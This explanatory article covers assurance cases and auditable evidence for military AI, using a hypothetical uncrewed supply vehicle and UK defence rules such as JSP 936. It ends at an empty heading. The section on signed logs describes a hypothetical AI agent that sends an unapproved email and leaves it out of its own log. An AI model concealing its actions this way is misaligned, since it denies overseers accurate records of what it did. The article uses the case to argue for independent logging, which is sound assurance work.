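# Auditable evidence in safety assurance cases for military AI

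## What is an assurance case?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Companies and armed forces write safety cases for reactors, oil platforms, railways and aircraft, partly to satisfy a regulator and partly to check whether they understand what could go wrong. In military use, "safety" means freedom from unacceptable harm to one's own forces and to third parties, and does not cover a weapon's intended effect on a lawful target.

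A much-quoted definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which asks for a structured argument and a body of evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Tim Kelly, whose work at the University of York in the 1990s shaped the field, held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying where and for what people will use it. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air regulator, follows him on this point in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*.

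### Where safety cases came from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) traces the first safety cases to the British nuclear industry's response to a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England. They date from 1965, when a new licensing law began to require them.

Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. Barrell (1992), then head of the government's offshore safety division, recalled that an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 changed how Britain dealt with major onshore hazards. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation,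 and regulations to that effect came in 1992. From 1994, after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a train crash at Clapham in 1988, railway operators also needed a safety case to run. High-rise housing was added most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Defence took a different legal route. No statute obliges a British arms supplier to write a safety case, but Defence Standard 00-56 does, and it binds the supplier once a contract cites it. (The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 later exposed how poor such a case could be.)

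Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because the idea looks sensible. This weakness carries over to AI. A well-made case does at least set out its reasoning so that other people can find fault with it, which a folder of test certificates does not.

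### Goals instead of prescriptions

Until the 1970s, British safety law was mostly prescriptive. After an accident, regulators wrote a rule requiring a specific solution to the risk it had revealed, but they could not write rules as fast as technology changed. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which grew out of a review led by Lord Robens, instead set goals and left operators to work out how to meet them. In a safety case, an operator explains how it has met those goals. Cullen thought the operator itself was the first audience, and called the case "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

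A checklist of prescribed tests also rests on an argument, but nobody writes it down. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) illustrates this with standards for electronic safety equipment, such as IEC 61508. An engineer first rates the risk that a safety function has to control and uses the rating to assign a Safety Integrity Level from 1 to 4. Tables then list the measures to apply at that level, and an auditor can confirm that the engineer applied them all. The committee settled why those measures make a product safe when it wrote the tables, and it typically had a simple function in mind, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone reaches in. A robot that steers around people in a busy yard may still meet every requirement in the tables, even though it isn't the kind of product the committee assumed.

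Military use strengthens the case for an explicit argument. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that this works because commercial flying is stable and well understood. Military aircraft go to new places and take on new tasks, sometimes against an enemy, so the Authority wants a single argument, with one owner, that covers the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings together.

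An operator who is free to choose the evidence may use whatever is already available. The Authority warns against this, and describes the result as "the best argument we can create from the evidence we have". It recommends that operators work from the top down instead. They would state the claim, work out what must be true for it to hold, and only then look for evidence.

### Claims, arguments, evidence, context, assumptions

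An assurance case is an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and within a given context. This definition comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current vocabulary of the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. Read literally, the requirement for soundness means that one false premise disqualifies the whole case. No reader can tell from a premise's wording whether it is true, so someone has to check, which is why it matters that the artefact is auditable. The previous edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), had a softer definition that did not require soundness but already included the word "auditable".

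A claim is a statement that is either true or false. In the standard's full definition, it limits the value of some property under stated conditions and for a stated time, and it can also limit the uncertainty about that value. The part of the standard on how to structure a case, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives the example of a memory board that fails less than 10⁻³ times a year. A sound argument can also deal with chance this way, by including the doubt in the claim as a number. "The board is reliable" is too vague to be a claim because nobody could say what would make it false.

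Evidence is the data that the argument refers to, such as results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. In the 2022 part each item of evidence has four fields:

- the artefact itself, for instance a test report
- the scope within which it applies
- its uncertainty, including the credibility of its source and the accuracy of the measurement
- the assumptions that go with it

A bare test result fills only the first field.

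The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Kelly said that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. He found that in practice people neglect the argument, supplying many reports without explaining what they are for.

Context specifies what the terms in a claim refer to. For the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment, the Military Aviation Authority lists four things to define: which aircraft, with which modifications and equipment; what counts as acceptably safe; which operations; and which environments. An assumption is a statement that the case's writers accept as true without proving it there. Assumptions often become rules that other people have to follow. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers. Its designer assumes that body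 heat shows through whatever the workers are wearing, so the site may have to restrict their clothing.

In the Authority's worked example, the claim is that aircrew are competent for their tasks. The argument is that they have qualified, that they fly often enough to stay current, and that examiners assess them periodically. Each of these three points becomes a claim of its own, with evidence such as course reports, flying orders and logbooks. A logbook is good evidence only if its owner keeps it up to date, so the Authority also asks for evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. Part of the evidence is therefore an ongoing activity that no single document can replace.

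The safety case for a complex system includes the whole argument and everything that supports it, which is far too much for one volume. Engineers therefore also write a safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment and points to the evidence. Reading the report alone is not enough to check the case.

The 2022 part of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard specifies the structure of an assurance case but sets no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a weak argument can still fully conform.

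### Two notations

Authors can write an assurance case as prose or as a table with columns for claim, argument and evidence, but many prefer a diagram for large cases. Two diagram notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals" and appear in rectangles. A goal can have a "strategy" beneath it, which explains how the goal breaks down into smaller goals. The branches end in circles called "solutions", which refer to the evidence. Context and assumptions have their own symbols, attached to the side of the element they qualify. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three main elements. A claim sits at the top, and an argument node beneath it explains why the further claims or evidence below support it.

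The choice between the two notations matters less than their advocates may think. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own sample diagram in PowerPoint. It believes a team that includes operators and maintainers will produce a more robust argument than one person who is expert in a specialised drawing tool.

### What machine learning takes away

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement down to the code. "The vehicle shall stop for obstacles" becomes a distance, the distance becomes a condition in a particular function, and a reviewer can read and test that function. Verification, which checks that the builders met the specification, consists mostly of this work. (Validation checks that the specification was what the users needed.) The low-level tests are evidence about the whole system because a written chain links them to the top-level requirement.

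Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, explains how machine learning breaks the chain between a written requirement and the part of the system that meets it. A developer who trains a neural network to recognise people writes no rule for what a person looks like. The developer collects labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match the labels. The images express much of the requirement, but imprecisely. The loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes during training, expresses another part. If the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, the network receives the same penalty for mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign as for a harmless confusion, whatever the written requirement was. Requirements still influence the finished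 network, but only indirectly, and a reviewer cannot point to the place where it meets any one of them.

Dstl notes that it can also be hard to know what to change when a neural network fails a test, whereas a programmer can usually find the fault in ordinary code. It concludes that engineers can still produce individual pieces of evidence for an AI system, but that the pieces do not fit together as well as they do for a traditional system.

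Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables of prescribed measures would work for machine learning, for two reasons. First, the existing standards never state how effective their software measures are, so nobody can show that a new measure for AI is as good as an old one. Second, a safety function at the highest integrity level may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while they put the usual error rate of learned classifiers at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the customary precautions. That was a gap of between ten and ten thousand times for common tasks in 2022, and models have improved since. Adler and Klaes instead propose an assurance case for each system, in which the developer argues that the chosen measures are enough for that system in the place where it is used.

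### An example: the supply vehicle

Suppose an army runs an uncrewed supply vehicle on one of its bases. It drives on roads where soldiers and civilian staff also walk, day and night. It brakes to a stop when a neural network detects a person ahead in the camera feed.

Two words need fixing before anyone can write a claim. An encounter is one occasion on which a person is in the vehicle's path, or steps into it. A miss is an encounter in which the network fails to report the person while the vehicle still has room to stop. The case then looks like this:

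- Claim 1: On the roads of this base, by day and by night, the vehicle is acceptably safe for people on foot.
  - Argument: The vehicle can hit a person only if it misses them or fails to stop for them, so the case deals with each of these failures.
    - Claim 2: The vehicle misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters.
      - Evidence for claim 2: records of encounters by day and by night (none yet).
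    - Claim 3: Whenever the network reports a person in time, the vehicle stops before reaching them (evidence: braking trials, none yet).

A reviewer can question the case even without results. The argument covers detecting people in the path ahead and braking when one is reported, but not reversing into someone outside the camera's view. Either the context has to forbid reversing or the case needs another claim. The context also needs an entry defining "acceptably safe". A vehicle that met 20 people a day and missed exactly 1 in 1,000 would miss somebody about every 50 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how fast the vehicle drives and how easily people can get out of its way, and a named person with the authority to accept the risk has to decide. The reviewer can also question the assumptions, such as that the headlamps show enough of a person at night, or that the network can detect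 a soldier in camouflage, which is meant to defeat this kind of detection.

Braking is familiar engineering, so a reviewer can trace claim 3 through the vehicle's weight, its tyres, the road surface and the brake controller's code. Claim 2 depends on the network, and a reviewer can trace it only as far as a set of training images. The figure in claim 2 is also at the best end of the range that Adler and Klaes gave for learned classifiers. The comparison is rough because they counted single classifications, whereas an encounter lasts for many camera frames, which gives the network several chances. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, so a network that misses a crouching man in one may well miss him in the next.

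## What makes evidence auditable?

Suppose the supply vehicle's test team staged 2,000 encounters to test claim 2 and counted one miss, half the rate the claim allows. A reviewer who was not there has only the team's word for this unless the evidence is auditable, meaning that someone who did not produce it can trace it to its source, check it, and weigh it against the claim. British defence rules require assurance statements to rest on auditable evidence, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept a particular report needs a more exact criterion.

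*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as sending email or querying a database, and distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened from the records. Auditability is a property the system has before any audit, because it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to work with. Accountability is the goal, which is reached when an auditor can establish whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible. Evidence can therefore be auditable before anyone has audited it, and a later audit cannot make up for missing records.

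### Six conditions

An item of evidence is auditable when:

- its producer has tied it to a named claim and fixed in advance which results would count against that claim
- it identifies the exact version of the system, the data and the test conditions
- it comes with its provenance, the record of where the data, the model and the result came from and what people did to them
- nobody can alter it without leaving a trace
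- another party can repeat the work or, failing that, inspect it
- it includes the unfavourable results

The list is a synthesis. The condition on unfavourable results applies an idea from financial auditing to tests, and the other five have fairly direct sources.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) borrows its condition on claims from professional auditors, who ask before taking on a job whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether they can obtain the evidence. The paper defines a claim about an AI agent as auditable if the claim's author specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

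Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support it, an auditor must show that the records captured every action and that every action complied. If neither is possible, the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. One missing field can be enough to make a claim undecidable because, as Nian and colleagues point out, nobody can check a rule if the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. For example, nobody could tell a rescue from a false alarm in a braking log that leaves out whether a person was there.

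Fixing the pass criteria in advance also protects a team from accepting good results on too little evidence. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, analysed a segment of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, and declared the pass criteria before running anything. The computed stresses were favourable, but Tan had also required evidence that they would change little on a finer mesh (the grid of small elements into which the software divides the part). That evidence was insufficient, so Tan did not pass the stresses and referred them to engineering judgement. This is a single case, and Tan also developed the framework it illustrates.

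Tan also attaches a version identifier to the AI system whenever a statistical guarantee depends on it, and the guarantee holds only for that version. For the vehicle, the report would have to identify the file of trained weights, the camera and the headlamps, and the roads, light, weather and clothing in the test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the vehicle now on the base uses the same network that missed one person in 2,000.

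*AIREP* (2026) summarises PROV-DM, the World Wide Web Consortium's general model for provenance, as describing entities, activities, agents, derivations and responsibility. For the vehicle, the image set and the trained network are entities, training is the activity that derived the network from the images, and the contractor who labelled the images is an agent. If the contractor turns out to have labelled crouching people as bushes, a reviewer can follow the links to every network trained on those images.

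*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists reproducibility and independence among the criteria for good evidence. Computation is the easiest thing to repeat. Zhao and colleagues, for example, reran a benchmark with the same software versions and got byte-identical output. The conditions of a field trial, such as a wet night on a military base, can't be recreated that exactly, so a reviewer could instead go through the raw camera footage and recount the misses.

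Auditors of company accounts check that the recorded events happened (occurrence) and that every event was recorded (completeness). Completeness matters just as much for tests. If a team ran five test campaigns and reported only the best, every record in the report could be genuine and the result would still mislead. Registering records with an outsider helps. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a 2026 internet standard under which producers register signed statements with an outside service, partly so that they cannot "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". But if the team never registered a bad campaign, an auditor would have no sign of it. The team would have to register its test plan before testing, so that an auditor could see that a result was missing.

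### Auditable evidence can still be irrelevant, insufficient or false

Suppose the team submits its braking trials under claim 2, fully documented and with every failed stop included. Any reviewer can audit these records, but they don't show whether the network detects people. The condition on claims makes the producer state how the evidence supports the claim. This lets a reviewer examine that reasoning and reject it, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. Often the mismatch is only partial. If all 2,000 encounters took place in daylight, they are relevant only to the daytime part of a claim that covers day and night.

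Relevant evidence may still be insufficient, either because there are too few encounters to support a rate such as 1 in 1,000 or because the records lack necessary information. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, calls it the "container fallacy" to treat the presence of a log as proof that it contains the answer. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases from the records of AI agents, damaged many of them in controlled ways, and tested whether what remained could establish facts such as who acted, on what authority and under which policy. Checking only for the presence of a trace, or for the right format, led to overclaims in 75% of cases, and checking for the presence of a ledger did so in 50%. Scoring each property separately produced no overclaims, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. The cases are synthetic, and Solozobov's rules for building them also determined the right answers, so although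 the results show how easily the mistake arises, they provide little evidence of how often real auditors make it.

A record can be intact and still be false. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a software library for keeping audit trails, states explicitly that a trail shows only what somebody recorded, and that the design assumes they recorded it honestly. If an observer writes "detected" after a near miss, every later check will confirm that the false entry is unaltered.

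Evidence can also be correct without being auditable. A driver who has followed the vehicle for months may be right that it brakes late for people in the rain, even though there is no record for anyone to check. A sensible reviewer would treat the remark as a reason to test the vehicle in the rain.

### Two ways of sorting evidence

A reviewer should look for different things depending on the kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases and sorted the evidence in them into seven families. The table lists the families, with invented examples for the supply vehicle.

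| Family | Example for the supply vehicle | What a reviewer should check, after Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical (tests, attacks by testers, user studies) | Staged encounters on the base | Whether the data are representative, the test is repeatable and the conditions of use are covered |
| Comparative | Its miss rate beside that of human drivers on the same roads | Whether the comparison is fair and the difference statistically significant |
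| Risk-based (calculations from a model of the risk) | Expected injuries per year, from traffic, speed and miss rate | Whether the assumptions are open and how far the answer moves when they change |
| Expert-derived | Doctors' estimates of the injuries from a slow collision | Range of expertise, stated reasons, stated uncertainty |
| Formal (mathematical proof) | Proof that the brake controller always obeys a stop signal | Whether the proof is sound and describes the system as built |
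| Operational | Braking logs from daily service | Whether the records are recent and authentic, and belong to this version |
| Mechanistic (how the model reaches its outputs) | A study of which parts of an image the network reacts to | No specific check |

The paper sometimes calls the risk-based family "model-based", where "model" means a model of the risk, not the AI. The families overlap by design, so a proof about one part of a system can count as both formal and mechanistic. By the paper's own mapping, about 40 of the studies explicitly use empirical evidence and only six use mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues also found that at most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment, and that many safety cases state no criteria for the independence, coverage, recency or reproducibility of their evidence. Without such criteria, a reader may be unable to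 audit a case's test results, even if there are plenty of them.

Tan sorts something slightly different. Any guarantee about a system holds only under certain conditions, which Tan calls obligations, and each obligation has one of four kinds of backing:

- proof, where a mathematical proof settles the matter
- empirical validation, where data support the condition with some statistical uncertainty
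- organisational authority, where a person or body with the power to decide has recorded a decision
- engineering assumption, where reviews, tests or past experience support the condition without proving it

In Tan's vocabulary, only proofs "discharge" an obligation. Obligations supported by other evidence are "satisfied with stated evidence", so the doubt stays on the record. But a proof covers only a formal version of the requirement. Someone with authority approves that version, and their approval does not show that it captures what people wanted. For instance, a proof might show that a vehicle's brake controller applies full pressure within a tenth of a second of a stop signal, but the vehicle could still slide into someone on ice.

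Lee's families describe where the evidence comes from, while Tan's kinds show how the condition behind it could be wrong. A single test report can involve several kinds. The miss rate from the staged encounters is empirical, the belief that the test roads resemble the rest of the base is an engineering assumption, and the decision that 1 in 1,000 is tolerable is organisational. If the report presents all of this as "test results", readers overlook the assumption and the decision.

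### A supplier's accuracy figure

A supplier offers the army a replacement network and states that it is 99% accurate. That figure alone meets none of the six conditions. Nobody outside the company knows which version it tested, on which images, or what it counted as a mistake. A useless system can also be highly accurate. If only one test image in 100 contains a person, a network that always answers "nobody there" is 99% accurate and misses everyone.

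Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing any score with that of a trivial rule and asking for results for each source of data. They demonstrate both on a benchmark of 1,187 AI agent configurations from six sources, which tests rules for spotting agents with more permissions than their task needs. The benchmark uses F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 depending on the source. Flagging every agent scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the rules on two of the sources.

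The 0.961 is also weak evidence of performance. On that source, a rule that used only the order in which the configuration listed things scored 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the data was assembled. The army would want the supplier's results for night, rain, crouching people and camouflage, each with the number of images tested and the images the network got wrong.

### A model card

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a trained model, typically its intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. A data card does the same for a dataset, with details such as who collected it, who labelled it and what is missing from it. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters, tools and human checks around the model. The supply vehicle needs all three. Its network learns about people mostly from training images, so a reviewer may learn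 more from a data card that gives the number of night images, or of images showing soldiers in camouflage, than from the model card.

The components around a model belong in a system card, and documentation at this level is the least developed. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a filter on the model's output, and it leaves whole systems to future work because practice there is less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

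A good card meets the condition on versions and part of the condition on provenance. It cannot meet the others alone, because it is a summary by the producer, who chooses which results to include. The NIST draft, which is voluntary, acknowledges that producers have a reason to omit some evaluation results, since results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker. A model card is best treated as an index to test reports, which are the evidence if a reviewer can obtain them. Without those reports, the card's figures are unsupported claims.

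### A classified trial report

An army tests the vehicle in conditions that it wants to keep secret, and classifies the report. For a reviewer with the right clearance, the report may meet every condition. A reviewer without clearance can confirm none of them. Auditability is therefore relative to a reader, and a safety case that cites the report should state who is able to open it. (Who gets that access is a matter of law and institutions as much as of evidence.)

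Technology can narrow the gap a little. The standard that Birkholz and colleagues describe lets a producer encrypt a statement before registering it, so an outside service can record that the statement existed on a certain date without reading it. Years later, a cleared reviewer could confirm that nobody had swapped the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a way to audit AI assessments of grant applications. The model runs in a sealed area of a processor, which signs a set of cryptographic fingerprints of everything involved. Using these and a list of approved components, an outsider can check, without seeing the model, that the approved model and instructions ran, that the input was the file the applicant submitted, that nobody edited the output, and when the assessment ran. A defence ministry could use this method to show that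 the model it tested is the one it bought. The method would not show whether the trial was any good, because the processor cannot verify what was physically present at the test site.

### A signed log

Logs that reveal tampering rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. A digital signature also proves who vouched for the entries, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Nian and colleagues grade logs from no protection through append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries) and hash-chained to signed. They found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

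*AuditWeave* stresses that this is tamper-evidence, not tamper-resistance, because it lets a reader detect changes but doesn't prevent them. Someone who controls the storage could still avoid detection by changing an entry and recalculating the chain from that point. The usual defence is to deposit the latest hash with an outsider. For example, the test team might send it to a safety regulator every evening. Registration serves the same purpose, since the service adds each statement to an append-only record and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. Birkholz and colleagues admit that a signature may still pass verification after people have found the signed information unreliable.

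Omission is the more serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. Their general proof compares two possible months. In one, the agent sent three emails, all with approval. In the other, it also sent an unapproved fourth and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, signatures included, so no sound rule based only on the log can conclude that every email had approval. A preprint that Zhao and colleagues cite tested this with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

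This is a very serious problem for the supply vehicle, because misses are the events its own log is most likely to lack. The team needs a second record that the vehicle does not write, such as footage from roadside cameras run by the base's security staff, and someone has to compare it with the log.

### An expert's signature

An experienced safety officer signs a statement that the headlamps show enough of a person for the network to work at night. In Tan's terms the signature is organisational evidence, which shows that an identified person with the authority to decide did so. Tan insists that this authority does not imply the decision is correct. Tan also cites research which found that over-reliance on automated advice affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it, so an officer who has watched the network succeed all afternoon may not be the best judge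 of where it will fail.

Zhao and colleagues make the related point that a record can establish that someone approved an action beforehand, but not what they understood when they approved it.

The signature is more useful when the officer adds what Tan requires for any such decision: a written rationale, a list of the evidence consulted, and a label on anything an AI system contributed. A reviewer can then look at the same footage and disagree. If the officer consulted two colleagues and one declined to sign, the file should also record the refusal.

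## What evidence do defence ministries require?

A careful army would ask the safety officer for that written rationale, but whether it has to depends on its ministry's rules, which differ between Britain and the United States. A British supplier of a safety-related system normally has to write a safety case, and the ministry's AI policy requires it to include the risks of AI. American rules call for hazard records, high-level reviews and tests, but no general rule requires a written argument connecting them.

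### The annual statement

The main British rules on military AI are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. All ministry staff have to follow it, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts. It covers systems such as language models that handle personnel matters and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, but not search engines or office tools whose output carries little risk. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A cover note says that many of the supporting tools are unfinished, and describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

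Paragraph 99 of JSP 936 requires the executive board of each large organisation within the ministry, such as the Army, to send a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance every year to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The board must support the statement with "appropriate, auditable evidence", but JSP 936 does not explain what makes evidence auditable.

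According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits the organisation's statement. These officers make sure that processes, policies and escalation routes exist. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for assuring any particular system. The evidence behind a statement is therefore mostly about the organisation, such as whether it trains its staff and keeps track of its AI projects. The Army could submit a well-documented statement without showing that the supply vehicle detects people at night.

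The ministry published only a summary of the statements, with no test results for any system. It concludes that governance keeps pace with the use of AI, but bases this on the organisations' own accounts. The less favourable findings are easier to believe. The biggest problem across the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, and the ministry admits that it is still turning its policy into guidance for specific uses.

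### Evidence about a particular system

Paragraph 76 of JSP 936 requires a team to set performance targets for the AI in its operating context and to demonstrate them "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". The UK Ministry of Defence deliberately gives no scale for converting risk into confidence. Risk owners, who have the authority to accept the remaining risk, judge whether the evidence is adequate. For the supply vehicle, the team would have to set a target such as one miss in 1,000 encounters, and the risk owner would decide whether one miss in 2,000 staged encounters was enough evidence that the vehicle met the target.

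When AI replaces an older system or a human, the team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The ministry calls a related principle "Globally At Least Equivalent". To apply it, the army would first need to know how often human drivers on the same base fail to notice someone on foot. Accident reports would not contain that figure, because most of these lapses do not cause a collision.

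Paragraphs 169 to 173 set out the rules on verification and validation. A team must demonstrate the AI across its operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it is designed and shown to work, including at the domain's boundaries and in realistic edge cases. The team must also show that the AI behaves safely when an input falls outside the domain. If the vehicle's domain is the roads of the base by day and night without snow, the team has to test it at dusk and in heavy rain. It also has to show what the vehicle does when snow starts to fall, and the vehicle should probably stop.

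The team must also keep three sets of data apart: one to train the network, one to decide when to stop training, and one for a separate team to verify the result. JSP 936 recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. If all three sets came from one week of filming, the same soldiers in the same jackets could appear in each, and the network's score would be a poor guide to its performance next winter.

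Paragraph 173 is weaker than the rest because it states only that a team "should" provide evidence that its verification and validation were sufficient, such as figures for how much of the design domain the tests covered. The tests are compulsory, but showing that they were sufficient is only good practice, even though a reviewer of an assurance case would want that evidence first.

Teams must record the provenance of data from collection until the AI uses it, and must keep all data that influences the output under version control as strict as that for the AI itself. A reviewer would need this record to trace the mislabelled images of crouching people, but secrecy can prevent the reviewer from seeing it. A model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification, so one secret image set can restrict who may examine both the images and the network.

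### Evidence from suppliers

Paragraphs 198 to 202 apply the same standard to AI that the ministry buys as to AI that it builds. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to find its own way to fill the gap. For a safety-related use, the team must require the supplier to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, as well as evidence to support the safety argument. Suppliers who build on other companies' software must explain why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The provenance of all training and testing data, including third parties' data, must also be assured and documented.

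A supplier that adapts a commercial model may be unable to meet the last requirement, because the model's developer may never have disclosed its training data. JSP 936 acknowledges that commercial components are harder to assure than purpose-built ones, but does not exempt them from the provenance requirement.

The evidence a team can get also depends on the contract. The ministry advises that contracting conditions "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, and a team that overlooks this may later need evidence that the supplier is free to withhold. The organisations in *Laying the Groundwork* reported uneven capability among suppliers and a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

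Ministries can instead require suppliers to produce results on a platform the ministry provides. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform where companies can run their models on defence tasks. A score from a common platform is better evidence than a supplier's own claim of 99% accuracy, because the supplier doesn't choose the test. However, the ministry intends the platform for sorting promising products, and the best of five products may still be unsafe.

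### When the evidence falls short

JSP 936 uses the term "assurance risk" for risk in the assurance process itself, from causes such as imprecise requirements or unpredictable AI behaviour. Paragraph 206 says this risk will be too great in some applications, and "in such cases AI must not be adopted". This is the strictest sentence in the document, but it sets no threshold and does not say who should apply it. Paragraphs 17 and 18 also allow a team to tailor requirements that it cannot meet, provided it assesses and manages the additional risk. A team with weak evidence can therefore tailor a requirement instead of giving up the AI, and it will usually have a strong interest in doing so.

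Each use of AI gets an overall ethical risk rating. Those with the highest ratings go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, by exception, to ministers, while those with the lowest stay within the organisation concerned. The rating covers residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk if controls are in place "and working as intended". If the supply vehicle had a separate emergency brake, a team that counted on it could give the project a low rating before anyone had tested the brake, and the project would then never reach the people most likely to ask about it.

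### Does Britain require an assurance case?

JSP 936 does not explicitly require an assurance case. Paragraph 191 requires teams to analyse any safety risks specific to AI and include them in "the relevant wider safety cases", which assumes that those cases exist. Most safety-related systems should have a safety case under two defence standards that the ministry applies "where appropriate".

JSP 936 cites the 2023 version of Defence Standard 00-056, which covers the safety of the whole system, and a 2021 version of Defence Standard 00-055, which covers software and other programmable parts. Defence Standard 00-055 addresses no kind of AI except machine learning, so a safety-related planner built on hand-written rules may need additional requirements. The supply vehicle would need a safety case if its contract cited 00-056, and that safety case would have to include the network. A chatbot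 for personnel questions would probably not need a safety case, although JSP 936 would still apply to it.

In *Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry defines assurance as "gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument". This describes an assurance case well, but the ministry doesn't require every project to produce one.

### The aviation regulator

Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, gives more engineering detail. Its October notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), is guidance on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It starts from the problem Dstl described, that nobody can trace a requirement into a trained network. The Authority accepts that the resulting risks may be "difficult to quantify" in the safety case, but it wants the case to include all the risks and the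 uncertainty about any attempt to quantify them.

The Authority's design advice reduces how much anyone has to prove about the network. It says early uses of machine learning should have a model that stays fixed after training and works within a defined domain. Designers can also add a safety monitor, a separate component built with conventional techniques, to limit what the system can do. On the supply vehicle, this could be a radar that applies the brakes when something solid is within stopping distance. The safety case could then rest largely on the radar and its simple logic, which an engineer can check line by line, and less on claim 2. The team would still need evidence that the radar detects people, who reflect its signal more weakly than vehicles do.

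The Authority expects systems that keep adapting in use to cause "significant certification challenges" wherever safety depends on them. In uncrewed aircraft, they would probably leave an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a claim. Operators might have to compensate with manual overrides, kill switches or restrictions on use.

Applicants cannot rely on testing alone either. The Authority considers it infeasible to test that a system works correctly in every foreseeable operating condition, and does not regard testing as a substitute for evidence about how the developers built the system. Where no suitable AI standard exists, it still expects a safety case backed by trials, tests and analysis, and continued monitoring for counter-evidence after the aircraft enters service. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should agree its approach with the Authority in advance.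 Smaller drones get scrutiny in proportion to the danger they pose to other people.

### The handbook, and a guide the public can't read

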